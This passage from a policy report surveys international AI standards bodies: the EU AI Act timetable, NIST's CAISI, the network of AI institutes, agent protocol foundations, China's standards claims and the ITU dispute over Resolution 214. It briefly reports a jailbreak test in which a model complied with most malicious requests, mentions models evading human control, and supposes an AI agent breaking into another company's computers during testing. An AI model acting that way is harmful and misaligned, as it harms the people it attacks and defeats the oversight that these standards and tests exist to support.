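The committee's delay helped postpone legal duties that elected politicians had already adopted. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because companies had no standards to follow, and moved the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a note by the European Parliament's research service, puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

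The Commission can reduce its dependence on the committee by writing "common specifications" itself if standards are late or inadequate, and it wants to clarify when it may do so. In October 2026 it also proposed to let other standards organizations contribute and to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

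Working faster would not resolve the question of who writes the standards. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. Some of that is unavoidable, because companies employ most of the people who know how these systems work. But the standards also interpret fundamental rights, on which a software company's engineers have no special expertise. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up the related complaint that outsiders cannot see enough of how the standards are developed in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

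### The American centre and the network of institutes

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes voluntary guidance. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework sets out a management process with four activities: govern, map, measure and manage. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told CAISI to test models for national security risks and to oppose foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

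CAISI mostly works on evaluation. In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to good practice for running automated benchmarks on language models, and the next month CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents. CAISI wants industry to lead on protocols while NIST researches agent security and identity.

CAISI's tests have also served national competition. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Small details of the method are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, but CAISI chose the requests, the method and the American models. With an agreed evaluation standard, a Chinese laboratory could repeat the test, and both sides could at least discuss the same measurement.

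Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 to work on this problem together. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which drops "safety" and describes the work more accurately.

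The network's joint tests give the institutes practice in agreeing on a method. In the first one, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same benchmarks on one of Meta's Llama models and found that apparently minor differences in procedure changed the scores. A later exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The safeguards tended to work somewhat less well outside English, and the institutes found that they still needed people to check the models grading the answers. In July 2025 they moved on to testing agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.

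The network publishes its methods but has no procedure for adopting a standard. To give a method formal status, its members would have to take it to a body such as SC 42 through their national delegations.

### Who controls the agent protocols

MCP and A2A each began as one company's project. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, in June 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up under the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also backed the new foundation. Companies pay to join and can obtain seats on the board that controls the budget. The engineers who maintain each protocol decide its technical content, and governments have no formal role.

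This makes the foundation faster than SC 42. MCP went from publication to shared ownership by the largest American AI companies in 13 months. SC 42's guidance on generative AI took 25 months to go from proposal to committee draft. The comparison is slightly unfair to SC 42, which needed dozens of countries to agree on what the risks are, while MCP's developers only had to describe working software.

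A foundation can still have its work recognized as an international standard. The joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology lets approved organizations submit a finished specification for a ballot under its PAS procedure. The Linux Foundation did this with SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. CESI expects American companies to use this route for their de facto standards. National bodies could then vote on MCP, but only after others had written it and many products were already using it.

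For now the two groups have little contact. ISO's list of organizations with access to SC 42's documents includes the ITU, the IEEE, MLCommons, the OECD and the European Commission, but not the IETF or the Linux Foundation.

The IETF contributes to agent protocols mainly by supplying the standards they run on, including HTTP and the login system OAuth. In 2025 it also set up a group to work on how an automated program can prove to a website who operates it, which will matter more as agents do people's shopping and banking.

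Chinese standards bodies, like the foundations, are researching protocols for connecting agents. CESI reports early research in two committees, TC28 and a newer one under the industry ministry.

### China's committees

TC28 covers information technology. Its AI subcommittee, created in March 2020, is China's counterpart to SC 42 and deals with terminology, risk management, large models and the compatibility of chips with software. CESI says the compatibility work aims to address the "ecosystem monopoly" of Nvidia and two American software frameworks. TC260 handles the security of generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. The industry ministry's committee writes standards for its own sector, so the work of the three committees overlaps.

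The Chinese government sets numerical targets for AI standards. A 2024 plan, available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, covers both domestic and international work. According to CESI, the plan's goals for 2026 were to produce more than 50 new national and industry standards and help write more than 20 international ones. In August 2026, an industry vice-minister put the number of "key standards" for AI at nearly 200, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Has Formulated Nearly 200 Key Standards for AI Sector* (2026). Targets like these reward quantity, which matters when interpreting the results officials report.

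### The 78 international standards

On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international standards on AI (People's Daily Online, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026) divides the total into 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular industries, all in ISO and the IEC.

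The Chinese verb for what China did, *yanzhi* ("to research and develop"), covers unfinished work, and the announcement does not give the number of published standards among the 78. The examples in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (王 and 曹, 2026) are at very different stages. The first part of a series on predictive maintenance (using AI to forecast when a machine will fail) has been published. A standard on AI in the running of smart cities, involving experts from 16 countries, has only been approved as a project.

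To lead the generative AI guidance project, SAC filled in a form in April 2024, attached an outline, named a project leader and undertook to do the preparatory work. This gave China the first say over the document's structure and the risks it would mention. SC 42's members then had to approve the proposal, and any of them could demand changes to the draft. A project leader can steer the discussion and choose the wording that others have to argue against, but cannot publish a text that the rest reject.

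The leader also cannot make the others move faster. SAC planned a committee draft for August 2025 and publication in January 2027. The draft reached the committee stage on 8 May 2026, almost nine months late (ISO/IEC, 2026), and ISO still listed the document as under development in June. Chinese officials call it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI, which may be true but refers only to when it was proposed.

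It is also unclear how the 78 relate to earlier counts. In July 2025 CESI credited China with nine standards in SC 42, six published and three in progress. If all 29 foundational standards belonged to SC 42, China's total there would have more than tripled in 16 months. The regulator may have also counted standards from other committees on data or human-computer interaction. The 49 industry standards came through 15 Chinese technical bodies, and most of these standards probably belong to international committees on subjects such as manufacturing and cities. The total excludes ITU standards, although CESI credits China with leading 96 of the 100 standards from one ITU group on AI in multimedia.

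China's participation has grown. The regulator reported that nearly 400 Chinese experts take part in ISO and IEC work on AI, and that China has 155 registrations in SC 42, with at least one person in every working group. The Chinese term for the second figure means registrations, so a person who sits in three groups may be counted three times.

Officials named mostly industrial or administrative subjects: data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness, smart manufacturing, logistics, water supply and cities. A city's water company has good reason to want such standards, and Chinese suppliers would benefit if they resembled Chinese practice. These subjects have little to do with frontier safety, which means preventing catastrophic misuse of the most capable models or loss of control over them.

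Of the standards named in the announcement, only the generative AI guidance comes close to addressing frontier safety, and it will contain advice but no limits. SAC's form mentions that such systems could make it easier for untrained people to misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge or to write malware. It also covers hallucination, copyright, leaks of personal information and job losses, but not models that evade human control. The regulator did not publish a full list, so the 78 standards could include others on frontier safety, but officials would have had good reason to mention them.

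None of the documents that SC 42 published in the year to September 2025, whether China or another country led the work, limits what a frontier model may do. The subcommittee's plans do include a "potential AGI related topic", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The topic is five or more years away and belongs to the one working group that China convenes.

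## The dispute over the ITU's role in AI

The ITU has no equivalent of SC 42, but most of its study groups now do some work on AI, and governments disagree about how far that work should go. An Asia-Pacific draft resolution, coordinated by a delegate from China Telecom, would have had the ITU-T write standards on AI safety. For PP-26, the United States proposed keeping the ITU out of AI governance, regulation and ethics.

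### What the ITU does on AI

The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists more than 470 ITU AI standards and related publications "in development or published". This is more than four times the equivalent total for SC 42, probably because it includes many telecommunications standards that merely use machine learning. The ITU's secretariat was also asking for more money for AI at the time, which gave it a reason to count broadly.

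Much of the ITU's work on AI is about running networks. Study Group 12 works on models that predict how good a phone call will sound, so operators can find bad connections without asking customers to rate their calls. According to an earlier ITU report, Study Group 11 is using AI to help divide a mobile network into "slices" for different kinds of customer. The radio sector is studying how AI could monitor radio frequency use. Study Group 21, which deals with multimedia, accounts for more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. It works with ISO/IEC on an image format that uses machine learning, and it has started work on robots.

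Other projects are closer to the agent protocols and model tests that companies and national institutes are developing. Study Group 13, which handled most of the New IP proposals, is working on how AI agents communicate and collaborate, and on a way to benchmark generative AI in telecommunications. Study Group 17, which covers security, is writing standards on threats to agents and on managing their identities. Study Group 5 has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, which companies outside telecommunications could also use.

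Agent identity shows how the ITU's subjects overlap with those of other standards bodies. When a customer's AI agent contacts a phone company to cancel a contract, the company needs to know whose agent it is and whether the customer authorized the request. Operators have checked their subscribers' identities for decades, so the ITU has a fair claim to the subject. But a website faces nearly the same problem when the agent cancels a hotel booking, and the IETF already has a group working on how automated programs identify themselves to websites.

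The secretariat's report lists no standard that limits what a model may do, and none on testing models for weapons knowledge or for attempts to evade human control. The ITU does cooperate with the bodies whose work it might duplicate. It runs a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications jointly with ISO, the IEC and the IEEE, and the collaboration has produced two papers on detecting deepfakes.

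The ITU's work on AI policy is harder to fit into a telecommunications mandate. In October 2025 it launched a course in Geneva on AI governance. Participants from 33 countries studied ethics, cybersecurity and law and drew up five-year plans. The ITU also supports national AI strategies and regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. It led the drafting of a statement on AI and children jointly with UNICEF and the UN's children's rights committee. The ITU and UNESCO also jointly chair a group that coordinates the AI work of more than 60 UN bodies and has drawn up ethical principles for the UN system.

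### How governments wrote Resolution 214

Resolution 214, which the United States wanted to change in 2026, was based partly on a draft by the United States and Canada, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). "ICTs" are information and communication technologies. The PP-22 conference received this draft three weeks before opening in Bucharest. European governments submitted their own draft, and the conference combined the two. *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*, by the campaign group Global Partners Digital, described the result as the ITU's first resolution specifically on AI.

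The North American draft was cautious, proposing that the ITU "continue to examine" how AI could make networks more efficient. The ITU would also help AI spread by extending access to networks, and share information about why AI needs good networks. A separate clause confined all the ITU's AI work to its existing mandate and core competencies. The draft also noted that the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO had already produced guidance on trustworthy AI, implying that the ITU did not need to write more.

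The adopted text, the ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), kept the limit on the mandate. It also kept, almost word for word, an instruction to focus on networks that support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient. The conference replaced the draft's instruction that the ITU "examine" the subject with one to "continue the work on AI related to telecommunications/ICTs", including studies and training. It removed the passage on existing guidance but kept a list of other organizations working on AI. It also told the Secretary-General to encourage the sharing of advice, particularly for developing countries, on the "opportunities and challenges" of using AI in telecommunications.

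These changes widened the draft a little, but the adopted resolution does not mention AI governance, regulation, ethics or safety. The only AI standards it mentions are those of other organizations, so the ITU-T's authority to write its own has to come from its general mandate and its own assembly.

The ITU's role under the resolution depends largely on how broadly one reads "telecommunications/ICTs". A program that predicts congestion on a mobile network is clearly covered. A government that wanted a large role for the ITU could also call a chatbot an ICT, because it runs on computers and reaches its users over a network. On that reading, the limit excludes almost no AI system. A government that wanted a small role could answer that the resolution's instructions concern the efficiency of networks and their capacity to support AI, which has little to do with what a chatbot tells its users.

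The secretariat traces its AI programme to several ITU and UN resolutions, not just Resolution 214, and governments have kept adding to them.

### The Asia-Pacific proposal on safety

The ITU's *Proposed draft new Resolution* (2024), which was before the ITU Council in June 2024, proposed creating an ad hoc group on AI within one of the Council's existing working groups. That October, the ITU-T's assembly in New Delhi adopted its own AI resolution, Resolution 101, which is unrelated to the Plenipotentiary's Resolution 101 on IP-based networks. The New Delhi resolution's title refers to standards work on AI "in support of" telecommunications and ICTs, so it keeps to the 2022 approach.

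A draft from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), the regional group of communications ministries and regulators, was more ambitious. The draft, *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, proposed a new resolution on ITU-T standards work to "ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". Its lead coordinator, Yuan Zhang, represented China and had a China Telecom email address. Representatives of India, Malaysia and Iran assisted.

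APT listed the draft on a website for the ITU's 2025 development conference, an odd place for instructions to the standards sector. The draft's title begins with the same words as the title of the resolution adopted in New Delhi, so APT may well have written the draft for that assembly. If so, the assembly agreed to standards work on AI but dropped the aim of ensuring safety from the title.

China Telecom had also sponsored some of the New IP papers, but this proposal was less of a Chinese project. APT presented it as a common proposal of the region, and the Indian coordinator had a government address. The phrase "in telecommunications/ICTs" could also keep its scope quite modest. A standard for testing whether an AI system that routes emergency calls fails safely would fit the title, and few governments would object to it. Under the broad reading of "ICTs", however, the same title could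 cover safety tests for any language model, and those tests would then go through an organization in which governments have the stronger say on policy questions.

The development conference adopted a less contentious resolution in Baku in November 2025. Under the resolution, the ITU's development sector is to provide technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that Egypt proposed it and that delegates negotiated for more than ten days, across 12 formal sessions. That effort suggests how much developing countries value the ITU's help with AI, even when no standard is involved.

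### The American proposal for Doha

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that he also rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". By the end of the month he had ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term. His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

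On 25 October the United States filed its amendment to Resolution 214, two weeks before PP-26 opened. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who once worked for the ITU, described it in the CircleID article *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*. By his account, the amendment would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

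Rutkowski opposed the amendment, so "prohibited" may be his own summary of milder wording. Other documents support parts of his account. The ITU's public index confirms that the filing exists and when it arrived, but does not label what it would change, as it does for the other 13 American addenda. The presidential order makes the change of name very plausible. The 2022 draft also supports his account of the resolution's North American origins, and its clause on the ITU's mandate shows that American officials wanted limits long before Trump's speech.

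He is less convincing about what the amendment would have removed. He presents Resolution 214 as a global consensus on activities, expectations and concerns, but the adopted text has little about concerns beyond two mentions of "challenges". Removing those mentions would have made almost no difference. The ban would have mattered much more, because the ITU was already doing the work it would have prohibited.

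The ban's effect would have depended on what "supporting" regulation means. On a narrow interpretation, the ITU would have had to drop its governance course and its advice on national strategies, but its engineers could have continued their work. A broader interpretation could have extended the ban to technical standards. For example, a standard for checking an AI agent's identity would support regulation as soon as a government cited it in a licence, and the ITU cannot control who cites its Recommendations.

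The new name could have narrowed the ITU's work as well. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A delegate reading the term literally could have argued that the amended resolution no longer covered a program that predicts the quality of phone calls. If the Americans meant the same technology as before, the change would only have made the ITU's terminology differ from that of ISO/IEC, the OECD and European law. At the time of the filing, the science adviser still had about a month to define the term, and Giella found some federal agencies still using "AI" in December.

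There is a reasonable case for a narrower mandate. Telecommunications engineers have no special knowledge of ethics, UNESCO and the OECD already have principles on AI, and SC 42 writes standards for managing AI. The American government may also have been concerned about China's influence. By CESI's count, Chinese organizations lead work on nearly all the standards from the ITU's group on AI in multimedia, and a wider mandate could allow them to lead work on more.

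But that concern is about who writes ITU standards, and a ban on ethics and governance work would have done little to address it. Work on image formats and speech models could have gone ahead under the narrow interpretation, with the same people in charge. The governments most likely to lose out were those that use the ITU's training because they have few AI specialists. They would have had to get advice elsewhere, possibly from the companies they were supposed to regulate.

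The American objection had also changed since 2022. The earlier draft objected to the choice of forum, citing other international organizations that had already produced guidance. In September 2026 Trump rejected international control in general, so moving the work from the ITU to UNESCO would not have satisfied him. Meanwhile the ITU's programme had grown under its American Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. A review she started in 2025 identified more than 100 AI activities, and her secretariat then asked for more money.

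### The other proposals and the result

By early November, the conference had received five other proposals to amend Resolution 214. They came from the African Telecommunications Union, the European group CEPT, the Arab States, Australia, and China together with India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls all five "modest", but he was comparing them with an amendment he considered extreme, so they may not have been equally modest. Nothing in his account suggests that any of them would have made the ITU a regulator of AI.

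Canada did not join the American filing, although it had co-sponsored the 2022 draft. The Asia-Pacific states had agreed on joint amendments to other resolutions, but Australia filed its AI proposal alone and China filed with only two partners. The region's governments may have run out of time to prepare a joint text, or disagreed about what it should contain. India worked with China on both the Chinese proposal and the earlier one on safety, so the dispute was not simply between China and governments wary of it.

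Like the internet resolutions, the revised Resolution 214 is in the restricted Final Acts, so its exact wording is not known outside the ITU's membership. The ITU's closing announcement gives only the main points. According to Gibson, governments agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", to support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient ICTs, and to help developing countries build skills.

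The announcement uses "AI" throughout, so the American attempt to change the name very probably failed. In one respect it also goes further than the 2022 resolution, which did not ask the ITU to support international AI standards. But its reference to efficient ICTs is close to the old formula, and a government that prefers the narrow reading can still cite it.

Whether the conference adopted the proposed ban is less clear. The announcement does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics, either as tasks for the ITU or as subjects it must avoid. The conference may have left them out, as it did in 2022. Or the United States may have accepted the rest in exchange for a milder limit, which the ITU would be unlikely to publicize. An outright ban would be hard to reconcile with the ITU's part in the UN's new AI bodies, one of which has "governance" in its name.

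### Other places to discuss AI

The UN General Assembly approved the terms for both bodies in August 2025, as Bogdan-Martin notes in her foreword to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI and report annually without prescribing policy. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026, AP (2026) reported. The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN member states. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, with chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Aragba-Akpore's *AI beckons to everyone everywhere* (2026).

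Neither body can bind a government or write a standard. The ITU provides their secretariat together with UNESCO and the UN's technology office, so it takes part in discussions well outside telecommunications. The General Assembly gave it this role, but the ITU's members could still try to stop it from contributing staff.

China has proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced the plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Chinese officials suggested basing the organization there. They said WAICO would help countries align their development plans, governance rules and technical standards, and that China would work out the arrangements with governments that wanted to join. In an action plan issued at the same conference, China looked to the ITU, ISO, the IEC and industry for the standards themselves. As proposed, WAICO would therefore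 be a place for governments to agree on what they want from standards bodies, much as the ITU's regional groups do before a conference.

Brookings wrote *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) for a meeting in July 2026. Two months later, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. The dialogue could matter a great deal in a crisis because the two countries develop most of the leading models. However, it includes no one else, and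 a spoken understanding between presidents contains no technical specification that engineers could implement.

On 9 November, the day PP-26 opened, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Unlike the UN bodies, it commits some of the companies that build the most capable models, though each can largely decide when outside testing is appropriate.

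OpenAI had called in September for the United States to lead the development of technical standards for AI. This position created no forum and bound nobody, but it shows that a leading developer wanted standards as well as voluntary promises. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since American agencies and companies would probably start from methods that American laboratories already use. About seven weeks later, OpenAI signed the Paris Call, which the US government did not sign. This suggests that the company was prepared to work through more than one route.

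| | Who takes part | What it can do | Does it write standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 governments; companies and other organizations can join its sectors | Issue voluntary Recommendations, train officials, advise governments | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish assessments | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and others consulted | Discuss policy | No |
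| WAICO, as proposed in 2025 | Governments that choose to join | Coordinate policies and projects | It would align them; other bodies would write them |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Hold talks, exchange warnings about incidents | No |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Record voluntary promises | No |
| OpenAI's call | One company | Try to persuade the US government | No |

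The ITU is the only organization in the table that already writes technical standards, but several of the others will need such standards. Signatories of the Paris Call cannot share useful alerts until they agree on what counts as a serious incident. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, one signatory might report it within hours and another might treat it as an ordinary software fault. The signatories also need a common way to record which model was involved, what it did and whether it is still running. The American and Chinese governments face the same problem with their incident channel and would have to solve it with far less trust in each other's reports.

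## What the New IP case predicts for AI standards

The Paris Call's signatories need common definitions of an AI incident, and so do the two governments with an incident channel. New IP suggests how a contest over such standards might go, because it set a government-backed proposal against the engineers who maintained the existing standard. The argument from New IP to AI has four premises:

1. States seek advantage through international standards.
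2. An established technical body can block a rival to its own standard.
3. Users lose if they split between two incompatible standards.
4. Approving a standard changes little unless people adopt it.

If all four premises hold for AI, a government that takes a proposal to a friendly organization will meet resistance from whoever already does the work. It will also struggle to win over users, who don't want a split. At best it will get a document that few people use, and one common standard will survive. All four premises fit New IP reasonably well, but some fit AI badly, and how badly depends on the kind of standard.

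### What a state gains

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that setting standards can strengthen a country's technological lead and give its companies an advantage abroad. They worry that cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, will also spread Chinese standards. China's announcement of 78 international standards suggests that its officials also see standards as a form of influence. The United States wants industry to lead on agent protocols, which suits it because American companies wrote MCP and A2A.

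Governments have less reason to promote safety limits than to promote protocols, or tests on which their own models do well. The sponsor of a protocol gains when foreigners adopt it, but a government that proposes a strict limit on risk also restricts its own developers. It gains an advantage only if its rivals find the limit harder to meet. This may partly explain why China's list of 78 has so much on factories and cities and so little on frontier safety.

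A proposal can also benefit its sponsor without becoming a standard. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's work on AI governance may be more performance than substance, but they still expect it to earn goodwill in developing countries. If they are right, a stalled proposal at the ITU would not necessarily be a failure for its sponsor.

### No one has change control over AI safety

The IETF could claim change control over IP because its own engineers had written the single specification. AI safety has no such specification. SC 42, the European committee JTC 21, China's TC260, the network of AI institutes and the developers themselves all work on parts of the subject, and none of them can require the others to submit proposed changes to it first.

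Even in the New IP case, the IETF could not block the proposal by itself. Governments and operators blocked it inside the ITU, where decisions needed consensus, and the IETF gave them arguments and a working alternative. In the MPLS dispute, the IETF had less support in the relevant study group, and the ITU-T approved a second standard over the IETF's objections.

Opponents of an AI safety standard could still block it in one organization. In SC 42, they would need just over a quarter of all votes cast. But the sponsor could then take the text to the ITU, issue it as a national standard or look for partners in WAICO, which, according to ANSI (2026), has been launched in Shanghai. Opponents could not point to a standard that everyone already used, as New IP's opponents could.

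A single international body with real authority might prevent this kind of forum shopping. In *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) thought a well-designed body could help, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. They also pointed out that forum shopping can be beneficial. Their caution suits AI safety, because a central body created now would have to set limits before researchers have agreed on how to measure many of the risks.

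### Compatibility and restraint

The most important difference between New IP and AI safety is in the premise about splitting. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) divides standards into two types according to adopters' incentives. Each user of a "network standard", such as Wi-Fi, gains when others adopt it, so people need help to agree on a standard but little pressure to keep to it. With an "enforced standard", such as a limit on pollution, each company would rather let the others bear the cost, so someone has to check compliance and punish or reward the companies.

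Suppose two developers are each considering a safeguard against misuse that costs $10 million a year. Each developer that adopts it reduces the expected cost of a serious incident, such as lawsuits and new restrictions on the industry, by $6 million for itself and $6 million for its rival. The net result for the first developer is:

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| First developer adopts | +$2 million | −$4 million |
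| First developer does not adopt | +$6 million | 0 |

The first developer is $4 million better off without the safeguard, whatever the rival does. The same is true of the rival, so neither adopts it, although both would gain $2 million if they both did. The rival's decision doesn't change the $4 million because the safeguard does not have to be compatible with anything. In the model of network adoption, by contrast, every network that switched made switching more attractive to the rest.

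A law with a penalty of more than $4 million would change the outcome, and so would a large customer that refused to buy from developers without the safeguard. Some safeguards also save developers more than they cost. If this one saved its owner $12 million instead of $6 million, both developers would adopt it without a standard. But a developer's savings don't include much of the harm from a catastrophe, because outsiders would bear it.

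### The gain from recognizing one another's tests

Evaluation standards fall between these two types. They don't make two models work together, but they can save a developer from repeating the same test for every government. This requires mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's test results.

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in five markets, and each requires a safety test that costs $2 million:

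| Arrangement | Tests needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each market requires its own test | 5 | $10 million |
| Three markets recognize one another's results | 3 | $6 million |
| Two blocs, with recognition inside each | 2 | $4 million |
| All five markets accept one result | 1 | $2 million |

Full recognition saves $8 million per model, while recognition only within each of two rival blocs saves $6 million. Moving from two standards to one therefore saves only another $2 million. Splitting a network protocol between two blocs would cut or degrade every connection between them, so the economic pressure to avoid two evaluation standards is much weaker than the pressure that helped protect IP.

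These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out time. If each test takes six weeks and the developer has to do them one at a time, five tests take 30 weeks. If the developer plans to replace the model within a year, that delay could matter more than the fees.

How much a company gains from ending a split in standards also depends on its size. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that duplicated assessments work as a trade barrier that hurts small companies most. A leading developer can easily pay $10 million, but a start-up may have to give up three or four of the markets. Faveri and colleagues make a similar point about the 1990s split between the GSM and CDMA mobile phone systems. Companies such as Nokia, Qualcomm and Verizon could afford the split, but smaller handset makers could not support both systems. The companies that can send the most engineers to standards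 committees may therefore have the least to gain from ending a split.

### Tests that have to stay secret

Anyone could read the specifications for IP and check whether a router followed them. Secrecy was one of the main objections to WAPI. But some AI tests stop working if developers can read them, because a model trained on the questions will score well without being any safer. Questions about weapons can also be dangerous to publish, since a good question may show an attacker which step of a process matters.

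A committee of 75 countries cannot circulate secret test questions for comment. It can only standardize the procedure, such as how to choose the questions, how many attempts the model gets, who grades the answers and what the report must contain. A government that accepts a foreign test result therefore has to trust the laboratory as well as the standard. The United States is unlikely to accept a secret Chinese test of a Chinese model, and China would have the same doubts about an American test.

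One partial solution is for two laboratories to each write 500 secret questions to the same public specification and test the same model. If the model's true failure rate is 5%, the two scores would usually differ by no more than about 2.7 percentage points through chance alone. A bigger gap would suggest that the laboratories had interpreted the specification differently. Neither would have to show the other its questions, but each would need access to the other country's model, which its developer might refuse.

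Faveri and colleagues describe the problems that arise when there is no agreed way to measure something. In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. The definition was precise, but laboratories used different techniques and reached different conclusions about identical materials. A European project called NanoDefine then spent five years comparing more than 40 techniques and writing common procedures. AI evaluators have a similar problem. The institutes found that small differences in procedure changed a model's scores. NanoDefine's laboratories had an advantage over AI evaluators, though, because they could share the samples they were testing.

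### Adoption by a few companies

A standards body's approval alone probably changes little for any kind of AI standard. But this is less of an obstacle for AI than it was for New IP, because adoption can be much easier. Replacing IP would have required tens of thousands of networks to decide to switch. Only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models, so a safety standard could cover most of these models once perhaps ten companies had accepted it. They could even adopt it before any standards body approved it.

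Governments also have more leverage over ten AI developers than over all the world's networks. Wasi and colleagues give the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It spread without a treaty because an American executive order and later purchasing rules required suppliers to provide it. Government purchasing did little for OSI and WAPI because a protocol is useless until others install it. A safety report is more like the list of components, since a company can produce either one by itself.

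This also makes AI standards more fragile. If two of ten developers refuse a standard, they may be the two whose models most need it. Customers can move to them without losing a connection to anyone. Small developers that modify a downloaded model may never have taken part.

### The case for international AI standards, and its critics

Cihon's 2019 report was an early, detailed argument for using international standards to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He thought they could spread good practice, build trust between laboratories and governments, and let developers reveal something about their safety practices without publishing their research. He pointed out that weak agreements had sometimes led to stronger ones. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer, for example, prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol, which countries enforced.

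His main example of an enforced standard was ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. By 2017 companies in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates, though certification could cost over $100,000 per site. He took this as evidence that companies will pay for a voluntary standard if customers or regulators reward them for it. He acknowledged that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets requirements for how an organization manages a problem but no common limit on the harm.

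Several of Cihon's judgements have held up. He expected SC 42 to matter more than the IEEE, and he warned that market forces would not produce safety standards for basic research, which is far removed from anything a customer buys. Seven years later, SC 42 still has no such standards. He also recognised the limits of trade law, noting that the WTO agreement does not cover fundamental research, lets governments deviate for urgent safety or security reasons, and had led to few successful disputes. However, he left out most of the ITU's work because its scope was narrow, and that work has since grown a great deal.

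In a report finished in November 2025 and posted online in January 2026, Faveri and colleagues worry more about the problems caused by too many rules. They found competing certification systems with no mutual recognition agreements, and no official guide to how one country's requirements relate to another's. They recommend agreeing early on definitions and measurements, building in ways to verify compliance, and keeping standards easy to revise.

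A standard agreed early can be hard to revise. One example is INSPIRE, a 2007 EU law on sharing environmental data, whose detailed specifications suited the static datasets of the time. The Netherlands later needed expensive additional software to use live air quality measurements, and Greece and Italy ran separate systems for domestic and EU use. An early AI standard could go out of date much faster than INSPIRE did.

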